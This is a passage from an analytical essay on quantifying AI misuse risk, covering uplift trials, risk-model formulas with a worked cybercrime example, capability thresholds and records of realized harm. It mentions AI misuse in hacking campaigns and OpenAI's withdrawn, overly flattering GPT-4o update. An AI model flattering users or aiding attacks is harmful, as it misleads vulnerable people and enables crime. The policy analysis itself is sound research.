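Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest fitting an equation that predicts uplift from a model's scores on several benchmarks, then running a new trial when the prediction reaches a worrying level. The idea is sensible, but it needs much more data than anyone has. Two trials a year, each with three models, would provide only 18 data points after three years, and the equation would still have to predict the effects of models more capable than any in the data.

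A twice-yearly schedule also means a model could be in use for up to six months before anyone knows how much it helps people. Righetti accepts this only where a company can reverse its decision, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it runs on its own computers. A company can't do that once people have downloaded the model. Righetti also wants developers to build safeguards before a trial shows they need them.

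The first trial measured how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. This baseline should stay useful for longer than the trial's result for particular models. Righetti gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a future result that would be easier to interpret. From a baseline of 6.6%, that would more than triple the success rate, and another trial of the same size would probably detect it.

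### Novices or experts

Critics of these trials object that novices are the wrong people to test. Members with graduate degrees led the biological weapons program of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, and a senior US biodefense researcher probably carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks. People like this may need help with only one or two steps, and they can recognize a wrong answer. A model could therefore make them more dangerous well before it could guide a beginner through the whole process. On this view, a developer that waits for novices to succeed will act too late.

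The usual reply is that there are far more novices than experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill huge numbers of people if they could. That is 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 with doctorates in biology. If these figures were right, AI would have to raise an expert's chance of success 1,500 times as much as a novice's to add the same expected harm.

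That is a good reason to keep testing novices, but it doesn't address the point about timing. If today's models barely raise a novice's chance of success, even a few experts could account for most of the added risk. The calculation also assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to want to cause harm, and nobody knows whether they are.

The little evidence on experts comes from written tasks. In OpenAI's test of GPT-4 with 50 experts and 50 students, the average gain in accuracy was 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students, but neither gain was statistically significant. Anthropic later reported that biologists with doctorates scored almost twice as high on a virus-related planning task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, experts in the relevant field mostly gain speed and help with problems, while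 experts in neighboring fields can use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The second group may deserve more attention than novices or specialists, because it is large and its members already know how to work in a laboratory.

No one seems to have published a laboratory trial with experts yet. Righetti agrees that such trials are essential and wants researchers to start piloting them now, but expects them to be much harder. Experts are hard to recruit, success is harder to define for original research than for an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight because it could produce dangerous knowledge.

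Experts also differ so much that two small groups could be badly mismatched. One solution is to have each expert do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without, and compare each person's two results. Half the experts would use AI first, so that practice on the first task didn't favor either condition. Researchers would still need pairs of equally hard tasks, and experts willing to do one task without AI.

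## Converting capability scores into expected harm

Capability tests and uplift trials produce success rates. To convert those rates into expected deaths or dollars of damage, an assessor needs a risk model, which quantifies a threat model by estimating how many people would try to cause the harm, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do. A risk model converts test scores into harm much as ReCiPe's conversion factors convert kilograms of carbon dioxide into damage, except that people have to supply most of the risk model's numbers by judgment.

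### The formula

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, divide misuse into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware attacks on large companies. For each pathway:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

One method is to calculate the expected harm from each pathway with and without AI, then add up the differences. The total is multiplied by an exposure factor, which depends on who can use the model. The factor is 1 for a model anyone can use through a public interface, 2 for one anyone can download, and close to 0 for one kept inside the company that developed it.

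added harm = exposure × sum over pathways of (expected harm with AI − expected harm without AI)

Suppose that gangs make 200 attempts a year to extort hospitals, that 5% succeed and that each success does $10 million of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year. A public model then attracts new gangs and helps all of them, so there are 300 attempts and 8% succeed. The expected harm rises to $240 million, of which the model added $140 million. If the developer let in only a tenth as much misuse, the added harm would be $14 million. (All of these numbers are invented.)

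### Success over a chain of steps

The probability of success needs its own model, because an intrusion succeeds only if every step does. The gang has to get into the network, run its code, gain an administrator's rights, reach the machines that matter and make somebody pay. The chance of completing two steps is the chance of completing the first, multiplied by the chance of completing the second for those who have completed the first. Extending this to *n* steps gives:

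probability of success = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

Each *p* is the conditional probability of completing that step given that all the earlier ones succeeded, so the product is exact even if the steps affect one another.

Multiplying the average success rates for each step can give a badly wrong estimate of how often gangs complete every step. Suppose half of all gangs are skilled and complete each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half complete each step 10% of the time. The average success rate is 50% for each step, and multiplying the two averages gives 25%. But most gangs that complete the first step are skilled, so 82% of the gangs that reach the second step complete it, and the true figure is 0.5 × 0.82 = 41%.

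AI models probably create the same pattern, since one that writes good malware is likely to hide it well too. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a report on a workshop with 22 experts, that most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, usually without good reason. Checking for independence takes a lot of work, because a risk model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be linked.

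Some steps can also be completed by more than one route. If a gang has a 30% chance of getting in by phishing and a 40% chance of getting in through a software flaw, and the two are independent, its chance of getting in by at least one route is 1 − (0.7 × 0.6) = 58%. An assessor who considered only phishing would underestimate the whole chain's chance of success by about half.

### The cyber example

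Anterola and colleagues apply the formula to cybercrime. They measure capability with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 runs. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 runs in one evaluation and 6 of 10 in a later one.

For the harm without AI, Anterola and colleagues use an estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure includes spending on defense and is far above the losses that victims report. Anterola and colleagues divide it among ten pathways, from mass phishing to attacks on critical infrastructure.

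For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They then assume that a publicly available model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 20% more attempts, and that 12% of these succeed:

16 million × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion a year

For ransomware attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year and $4 million of damage per success. AI adds 10% more attempts, and the success rate of these comes straight from the simulated attack:

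5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion a year

The added harm from all ten pathways totals $67.9 billion a year. To keep it below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1 / 67.9) of what it would be with public access.

Most of these inputs are guesses. Anterola and colleagues describe the numbers of attempts, success rates and exposure factors as their own priors, chosen to illustrate the method. They warn against using these values for release decisions without independent validation. They also chose the ten baseline figures to add up to $500 billion.

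The $1 billion limit comes from California's SB 53, where it applies to a single incident. The $67.9 billion is the total for a year of mostly small crimes, so a model that exceeds $1 billion on this measure wouldn't necessarily cause a catastrophe as the law defines it.

### Changing one input at a time

The table shows how changing one input at a time affects the result. The row for a perfect score extends the paper's arithmetic to a model that completes the simulated attack every time.

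| Input changed | Added harm with public access, per year | Exposure that keeps it under $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (6 of 10 runs, $500 billion baseline) | $67.9 billion | 1.5% |
| Model completes 0 of 10 runs | $49.9 billion | 2.0% |
| Model completes 2 of 10 runs | $55.9 billion | 1.8% |
| Model completes 10 of 10 runs | $79.9 billion | 1.3% |
| Baseline of $100 billion | $13.6 billion | 7.4% |
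| Baseline of $1 trillion | $135.8 billion | 0.7% |

The test score affects the estimated added harm much less than the baseline does. Raising the score from complete failure to perfect increases the added harm by 60%, while moving from one end of the baseline's confidence interval to the other multiplies it by ten. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, other common fraud, simple malware and ransomware attacks on small businesses, and the success rates for these pathways don't depend on the simulated attack. A model that failed every run would still add $49.9 billion, because Anterola and colleagues assume that it would help ordinary criminals as much as a model that succeeded.

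Even the part of the estimate that uses the score is uncertain. The testers planted a way into the simulated network, which makes it easier to break into than most large companies, so 60% is probably too high for real attacks. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the same probability by multiplying the probabilities of each step in a ransomware attack, and got 8.4%. They don't resolve the difference, and they use 60% in their total. Using 8.4% instead would lower the total to about $52 billion.

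Other choices make the total too low. The formula allows for existing attackers who do better with AI, but the worked example counts only the added attempts. If the 50,000 existing ransomware attempts on large companies also succeeded 60% of the time, instead of the baseline 50%, AI would add $32 billion in expected harm on that pathway rather than $12 billion. Automation could also increase the number of attacks by far more than 10% or 20%.

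The example also leaves out the help AI gives defenders. Anterola and colleagues calculate that if defensive AI canceled three-quarters of the added harm from common, low-skill crime, $30.7 billion would remain. But better defenses would also stop some crimes already committed without AI. If they prevented about 14% of the $500 billion baseline, AI would cause no net increase in harm. The $67.9 billion is therefore an estimate of what attackers gain, and is weak evidence of whether the world would be worse off overall.

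### A trigger that one success sets off

Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger for enhanced safeguards based on a model's rate of full completions on the 32-step attack, not on the dollar figures. Testers would use a fixed number of runs with a fixed computing budget, then calculate an exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence interval for the rate. The model would need enhanced safeguards if the lower end of that interval was above zero. The stated purpose is to stop the decision from depending on a single noisy result.

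The rule doesn't achieve this. A model that succeeds even once cannot have a true success rate of zero, so one success always puts the lower end above zero. For one success in *n* runs, the lower end of the 95% interval is:

1 − 0.975^(1/*n*)

If the model succeeds once in ten runs, the lower end of the interval is 0.25%. With one success in a thousand runs, it would be far smaller but still above zero. If the model never succeeds, the lower end is exactly zero. Requiring a lower end above zero is therefore the same as requiring at least one completion, and the interval adds nothing to the decision.

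A stricter rule could require the lower end of the interval to be above, say, 5%. A model would then need three completions in ten runs, so Mythos Preview would set off the trigger but GPT-5.5 would not. Anterola and colleagues prefer zero because they would have to defend any other number, and because no model from before 2026 had completed the attack.

There is a good case for the simpler rule, because a model is very unlikely to complete 32 steps by luck. Even one completion is therefore strong evidence of ability, provided the test environment worked properly. But the number of runs matters a lot, since even a weak model will probably succeed once if testers let it try often enough. Anterola and colleagues are right to want that number fixed in advance, because a developer could otherwise avoid the trigger by testing less.

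### Choosing the test

A test score that feeds into a risk model is a key risk indicator, a measurable quantity chosen to signal the level of a risk. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, give three main criteria for choosing one:

- Models have not saturated it.
- Researchers accept it as a meaningful measure, which shows in citations and its use on leaderboards.
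- Its tasks resemble the step in the risk model that it informs, in the judgment of experts on that risk.

For convenience, they also prefer benchmarks whose tasks people can rank by difficulty, and avoid those graded by another AI model, because replacing the grader would make old results useless. They rely on benchmarks because uplift trials and attacks by human experts, though more comprehensive, cost more and go out of date sooner.

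Meeting the first two criteria at once is hard because researchers need time to accept a test, and models may saturate it in the meantime. Cybench, a set of tasks from hacking competitions, was one of the two benchmarks that Murray and colleagues used in December 2025. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had rejected it because the leading models scored about 93%. They chose the 32-step attack instead, although nobody had yet replicated its results independently. Models may soon saturate that test too, as GPT-6.2 Astra has since taken over a much harder network in every completed run. Each time models saturate an indicator, experts have to link their risk estimates to a new one.

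### Asking experts for the missing numbers

No test measures how many criminal groups would use a model or how much more ransom they could demand. The usual substitute is expert elicitation, a structured way of collecting estimates from people who know the field. Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine that a particular benchmark task is the hardest one a model can reliably solve. The experts then estimate, for example, the probability that a criminal group with full access to that model would develop a given type of malware. They repeat this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which produces a rough curve from test score to probability.

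For each estimate, the experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They first work alone, then discuss their answers as a group and revise them. A computer draws a random value for each input from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times. The results form a distribution of possible yearly damage.

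As a small check on the process, Murray and colleagues sent an expert reviewer twelve probabilities and the reasons given for them, after falsifying three. The expert objected to all three, which suggests that reviewers can catch large mistakes, at least in cybersecurity. But the check involved only one reviewer and doesn't show that the other nine probabilities were right.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one kind, a ransomware attack by a criminal group on a small or medium-sized business. Their probability estimates were fairly close, partly because a probability can't exceed 1. They disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, and the disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks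 got harder. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the most capable models, which developers most need to assess.

Elicitation is also slow. One risk model can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for the other kinds of attack. On the attack that both groups assessed, the simulated experts gave similar probabilities but often much lower quantities. They were also more certain of their answers, but their confidence is weak evidence when there are no outcomes to compare it with. Jackson and colleagues point out that using language models this way is circular, because the tools estimating the risk are the same kind of system as the one being assessed.

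In seven of the nine cases, the estimated risk was higher with the AI systems of the time than without AI. Murray and colleagues nevertheless advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

### From a laboratory trial to an outbreak

Forecasters can also make the conversion in one step instead of multiplying separate estimates. Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, alongside their survey about the laboratory trial with 153 novices, asked 77 people for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion of damage. Accidental leaks counted as well as attacks.

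The median answer was 0.3%. A quarter of the respondents gave 0.005% or less, and another quarter gave 1% or more, so the middle half of the answers covered a 200-fold range. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning that AI had not measurably helped the novices. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%.

Parry and colleagues also asked what the risk would be if a repeat of the trial with newer models found a fivefold uplift, with 25% of the AI group succeeding against 5% of the internet group. The median forecast rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, which they describe as a doubling. If every such outbreak killed 100,000 people, the increase would add 400 expected deaths that year.

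A fivefold uplift need not mean five times the risk, since novices account for only part of it. If AI multiplied the novices' part by five and left the rest unchanged, that part would have to be about a third of the original risk to produce the forecast:

(0.67 × 0.3%) + (0.33 × 5 × 0.3%) ≈ 0.7%

The forecasters may not have reasoned this way. A fivefold result would also suggest that AI had become more capable in general, including when experts use it, so some of the increase in their estimates may reflect that. The forecasts show how people would revise their estimates after such a result, not how many outbreaks the uplift itself would cause.

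The survey also suggests that panels should include skilled forecasters as well as specialists. Virologists predicted that 30% of novices would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 40% with AI. People with strong forecasting records predicted 8% and 16%, which were closer to the actual figures of 6.6% and 5.2%. However, the groups were small, the comparison covers only one trial, and it is not yet known which group is better at forecasting outbreaks.

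Respondents' estimates of outbreak risk moved closer together in the second survey, after they had seen the trial results and one another's forecasts. This may mean they had learned something, but people can also converge on a wrong answer.

### Why there is no biological threshold

Anterola and colleagues also tried to apply their formula to biological weapons, but concluded that they couldn't set even a minimum threshold. In cybersecurity, analysts can use records of past attacks to correct bad estimates. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks, so experts have to use their judgment to estimate the number of attempts, the chance of success and the casualties. They can narrow their disagreements, but no data can show whether their estimates are right.

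No biological test both met all the criteria for a key risk indicator and covered the whole path to an attack. Models have saturated one widely used set of written questions about planning. They haven't saturated the Virology Capabilities Test, on which the best models score about 52% and human experts about 22%, but that test measures only whether a model can solve problems in laboratory work.

Anthropic's trials with people come closest to covering the whole path from capability to harm, but outsiders can't repeat them. Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores on a written protocol by a factor of 1.82 and Claude Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic then judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so the differences may be due to chance.

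This gap matters because the overall chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each step. If AI has already raised the chance of completing a planning step from 50% to 95%, further progress on that step can raise the overall chance by only about 5% in relative terms. The steps that still limit an attacker are mostly physical or depend on practical skill, and existing tests provide the least information about them. Anterola and colleagues would therefore base a future threshold on expert estimates of how much AI helps with these limiting steps, and ignore gains in planning. They suggest that the threshold could be triggered when AI doubles the overall chance of success.

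They also warn against relying on the limiting steps for safety. Laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design may make these steps easier, and a simple product leaves out the alternative routes that exist for some of them.

### Using estimates to set capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, suggested a limited role for risk estimates. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, for example by limiting how much a model may increase the chance of an attack that does a given amount of damage. It would then use risk models to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit without further safeguards. The company would rely mainly on capability tests for day-to-day decisions.

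They wanted risk estimates to inform capability thresholds but not to determine or replace them, because the estimates were still "highly unreliable". Regulators in some other industries use risk limits more directly. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. But aircraft engineers can specify most of the ways a part might fail, which nobody can do for a general-purpose AI model.

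A company can apply the same risk limit to different dangers, whereas hacking and biological thresholds written separately may allow very different amounts of expected harm without anyone noticing. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide that its model's risk is acceptable after learning how large it is. However, Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that such a limit gives the company a stronger reason to produce a low risk estimate.

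In the cyber example, the method can't yet be used to set a capability threshold. The threshold would be the score on the 32-step attack at which a public model adds $1 billion of harm a year, but even a model that fails every run adds $49.9 billion. Anterola and colleagues therefore justify their trigger by the fact that models had begun to complete the attack, and say that it would stand even if the harm figures changed. The risk model is more useful for working out how much a developer has to restrict access.

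### False precision

Many people who work on risk are uneasy about putting numbers on the expected harm from AI. An exposure limit of 1.47% sounds like a measurement, even though one of the figures behind it could be anywhere in a tenfold range and others are guesses. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe worried that very detailed models would give a "false sense of accuracy" where the data are poor. In those cases, small changes in the assumptions can change the result a lot. There are also no past AI catastrophes to test a model against, the way insurers can test a model of flood damage against records of floods.

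*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that an estimate for a rare or new kind of disaster may give only a very broad range of plausible values, which is little help to someone who needs a clear threshold.

One answer is to report less precise numbers. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) recommends estimating likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude. The $67.9 billion would become "tens of billions". Jackson and colleagues favor building several models with different assumptions. If the same safeguard comes out as most effective in every model, a developer can act on that result even if the estimates of total damage differ.

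A wide range of estimates is enough for some decisions but not for others. With public access, the added harm in the cyber example is between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion, depending on the baseline, which is well above the $1 billion limit. Even at the low end, the guesses about added attempts and their success would have to be about 14 times too high for the harm to fall below the limit. If the developer admits only approved users, the added harm is between $60 million and $630 million. That looks acceptable, but it depends on guesses that approved access lets through between 0.1% and 9% of the misuse, depending on the type of attacker. If the true shares were twice as high, the top of the range would exceed $1 billion. A regulator could reasonably use the example to argue against unrestricted access, but not to certify that a particular system for approving users is safe enough.

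Murray and colleagues also defend numerical estimates because such estimates can be proved wrong. If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistent yearly figures show no change, its developers have a good reason to revise it. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. Published numbers also let experts see which input they disagree about.

This is the stronger reply, and the cyber example supports it. Because Anterola and colleagues published their inputs, anyone can work out that the test score hardly affects the total and that the guesses about common fraud affect it far more. Readers could not have learned either fact from a statement that the model "significantly increases cyber risk."

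## Counting harm that has already happened

Testing a risk model's prediction of rising damage requires counting the damage, which records of realized harm make possible. These records also need no conversion factor, because they count the deaths and losses that people want to avoid. But much harm is never recorded, and a raw count means little unless it is divided by the number of people, uses or systems that could have produced the harm. If injuries linked to chatbots double in a year when use also doubles, the risk per use hasn't changed.

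### Six kinds of record

| Record | What enters | What it misses | Denominator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident databases | Events in the news that somebody submits | Private harm, and slow harm with no single event to report | None |
| Mandatory reports | Events that meet a legal definition and that the developer notices | Everything below the definition | None in public |
| Developers' monitoring | Conversations and accounts that a company's filters flag | Harm that happens elsewhere, and models running on other people's computers | Total users and messages, rarely published |
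| Victim surveys | Losses that a random sample of people remember | Very rare events, and causes the victim can't see | The population sampled |
| Insurance claims | Losses that a policy covers | Uninsured and excluded losses | Policies in force, mostly private |
| Court records | Disputes that somebody thinks worth a lawsuit | Harm with no obvious defendant, and private settlements | None |

The best-known public collection is the AI Incident Database. Contributors submit news stories, and volunteer editors review them and group them by incident. In January 2025 the database held 869 incidents based on 4,406 media reports, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025). An increase in entries could mean more harm, more use of AI or more journalists writing about AI.

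Developers can see requests to their models that journalists cannot. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described how a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organizations and broken into a few of them. Without Anthropic's monitoring, the victims might never have known that a model was involved. But a developer can't monitor attackers who switch to a model they can download, and it rarely learns how much damage an attack did.

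Surveys reach victims who never told the police. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches* (2026) used six waves of a US survey on identity theft to add up victims' financial losses, lost time and health care costs. The cost per victim fell from $1,110 in 2008 to about $245 in 2016 and 2018, but the national total still exceeded $7 billion in 2021. The 2021 wave predates ChatGPT, and AI's part would be hard to measure even with a newer wave, because people rarely know how a thief got their details.

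Insurers have good reason to measure losses carefully, but they are limiting what they cover. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to use standard wording from the data company Verisk to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. Losses excluded this way will not appear in counts of claims under those policies.

Lawsuits are slow, but they can force a company to hand over documents it would never publish. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general began investigating OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion and in October subpoenaed the company for more details about its models' security. The state sued in November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026) in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. OpenAI can contest that allegation in court.

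### What the reporting laws collect

California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the threat is imminent, they must tell law enforcement within 24 hours, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Members of the public can also file confidential reports through the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review developers' reports but does not have to review the public's, according to the law's text on the legal site Counsel Stack.

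There are no figures yet. The first summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to California's list of required agency reports. Outsiders will have trouble checking it because the California Legislature exempted the underlying incident reports from the state's public records law. Developers also don't have to report how much people used the model, so the summaries probably won't show how often incidents happen relative to use.

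The first count could be close to zero even though 2026 was an eventful year, because most kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), the state said that the Hugging Face intrusion did not meet the reporting threshold. The law therefore did not require a report of the intrusion, although the state later sued over it.

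In August, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring for serious incidents while developers are still training and testing a model. The company had lobbied against the law a year earlier, and one expert thought the change could also hold back smaller competitors (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026). Governor Gavin Newsom then told state agencies to work out how to add "a range of loss-of-control incidents" to the reports (Lost Coast Outpost, *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans*, 2026). In November, the agencies recommended wider reporting, but the legislature would still have to change the law.

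*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence for later policy. The law's current definition of an incident is too narrow for that purpose, because it leaves out most of the events a state could learn from before anyone is badly hurt. New York and Illinois have also enacted incident reporting requirements, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), so the wording matters beyond California.

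The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly. It covers a single death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. An incident counts whether the system led to the harm "directly or indirectly". Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report such incidents to the AI Office. The code of practice gives them two days for disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other harm. The five-day rule seems to cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. There seems to be no public count of these reports either.

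### Reported losses and actual losses

Records of cybercrime are much better than those of most harm from AI, but the official count is still far below the estimated total. The FBI received 859,532 complaints in 2024, with reported losses of $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues used a worldwide estimate of about $500 billion a year in their cyber risk model, about 30 times the losses reported to the FBI.

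Underreporting explains only part of that gap. Most people who complain to the FBI are American, while the estimate covers the world. If Americans bore a quarter of the worldwide cost, roughly their country's share of the world economy, the gap would shrink to about 7.5 times. The estimate's confidence interval runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion, which would put this adjusted gap between 1.5 and 15 times. The estimate also includes defense spending, which people would not report to the FBI as a loss, but it leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations.

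The larger figure is so uncertain because of how it was calculated. The researchers reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a survey of British businesses, a survey of American individuals and figures for security spending. They had to scale both surveys up to the whole world. The FBI's number is more precise, but it measures only what people report, and Anterola and colleagues treat it as a lower bound.

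The FBI's figures for 2025 were the first to separate out complaints that mentioned AI. The bureau received 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million, according to SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). They made up 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The bureau acknowledged that the AI figures may be too low, as iTnews reported in *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI losses and $8.6 billion of all losses.

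These complaints depend on victims recognizing that AI was used. Someone who sent money after a video call with a fake celebrity may realize it later, but someone who answered a well-written email probably won't. The 4.3% figure is therefore weak evidence of how much fraud involves AI. It also doesn't show how much of that fraud would have happened without AI.

According to figures in PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, total reported losses rose by 26% between 2024 and 2025, and complaints rose by 17%. Better AI could have contributed to this increase, but so could greater awareness of the complaint website or a few very large thefts.

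### Deciding what AI caused

Counting harm from AI also requires a decision about what AI caused, and two cases from 2026 show how much can depend on it.

In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool that belonged to Binance. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

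If realized harm includes every loss to which an AI system contributed, the whole $6.3 billion counts. If it includes only losses that would not have happened without AI, the amount counted depends on whether the hackers would have found another way in, and North Korean groups had stolen large sums from exchanges before. The choice of definition matters because this one theft is seven times as large as all the AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025. The theft also provides little evidence about models that help attackers, since the victim was the one using AI.

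The other case is a strike on a school in Minab, which killed about 120 children during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28. The US military was using Palantir's Maven system, which includes AI, to help select targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released its findings on the strike by late November.

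Suppose the officials are right that the strike would not have happened without all three failures. Correcting any one of them would have saved the children, so each failure caused all 120 deaths. Adding up the deaths caused by each failure would give 360. A database can reasonably record that AI contributed to an event, but a total of "deaths from AI" is not a share of all deaths, because the same deaths also have other causes.

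California's SB 53 excludes harm to which a model "did not materially contribute" and risks from lawful federal government activity, according to the text on Counsel Stack. A military strike might therefore never count under the law, even if it caused more than twice as many deaths as the law's threshold.

### Harms that nobody was testing for

Despite these problems, the case for putting actual harm first is strong. Victims can report injuries that developers never tested for because nobody had thought of the danger. People are also being harmed now, while some of the catastrophes in developers' frameworks may never occur.

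Rao and colleagues looked for such blind spots by comparing the 869 incidents with warnings from developers and researchers. The developers' warnings came from model cards, the documents that accompany models on Hugging Face, and the researchers' warnings came from a collection of 967 risks maintained at MIT.

| Type of risk | Developers' warnings | Researchers' warnings | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
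| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers wrote mostly about bias and toxic output (44%) and technical failures (37%). These also made up about half of the incidents, so developers had good reason to warn about them. But malicious use made up more than five times as large a share of incidents as of developers' warnings. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents.

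The comparison is weaker evidence about the companies that make the most capable models, because Hugging Face hosts models from hobbyists as well as large firms. Also, 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, and Rao and colleagues counted a warning each time it appeared, so a few much-copied cards could have a large effect on the developers' percentages. The incident data are biased too, because a deepfake scam makes a better news story than a slow decline in the quality of jobs. Rao and colleagues therefore regard researchers' greater attention to social and economic harm as foresight, not a mistake.

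Damage to mental health is a clearer example of harm that developers' tests missed. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had made ChatGPT too flattering and agreeable. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that OpenAI had no specific test for this behavior before release. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

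In October 2025, OpenAI published figures from its own monitoring in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that 0.15% of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these groups included about 1.2 million, 560,000 and 1.2 million people, with some overlap.

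These figures have a denominator, which few records of AI harm do, but they don't measure injuries. Many of the people in distress would have felt that way without a chatbot, and some may have found it helpful. To estimate the harm, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without ChatGPT. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so its estimates could change a lot as its methods improve.

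The figures led OpenAI to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. On a set of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, automated graders rated 92% of an updated GPT-5's responses as the desired kind, compared with 27% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so an ordinary user would have met far fewer bad answers. Still, a widely used model was doing badly on something OpenAI had not routinely measured, and the evidence that prompted the new tests came from people already using it.

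### What quiet years can rule out

Society can learn from the harm done by scams and bad advice because there are many cases and it survives each one. There are almost no catastrophes to learn from. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, treats that event as still to come. ChatGPT had been public for almost four years by then, which raises the question of how reassuring those years are.

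Suppose that major attacks happen at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of none in *T* years is e^(−λ*T*). The highest rate that the quiet years fail to exclude, at 95% confidence, is the one that would produce such a quiet period only 5% of the time:

λ = −ln(0.05) / *T* ≈ 3 / *T*

Four quiet years therefore can't exclude a rate of 0.75 a year, or three attacks every four years. If each attack killed 10,000 people, that would be 7,500 expected deaths a year. Excluding a rate of 1% a year would take 300 quiet years. (The death toll is invented.)

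A drug company can use the same formula to set a much lower upper limit on risk. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none dies from it, the company can exclude a risk of death above about one in 1,000. For an AI catastrophe, there is only one world to observe, and each year adds one observation.

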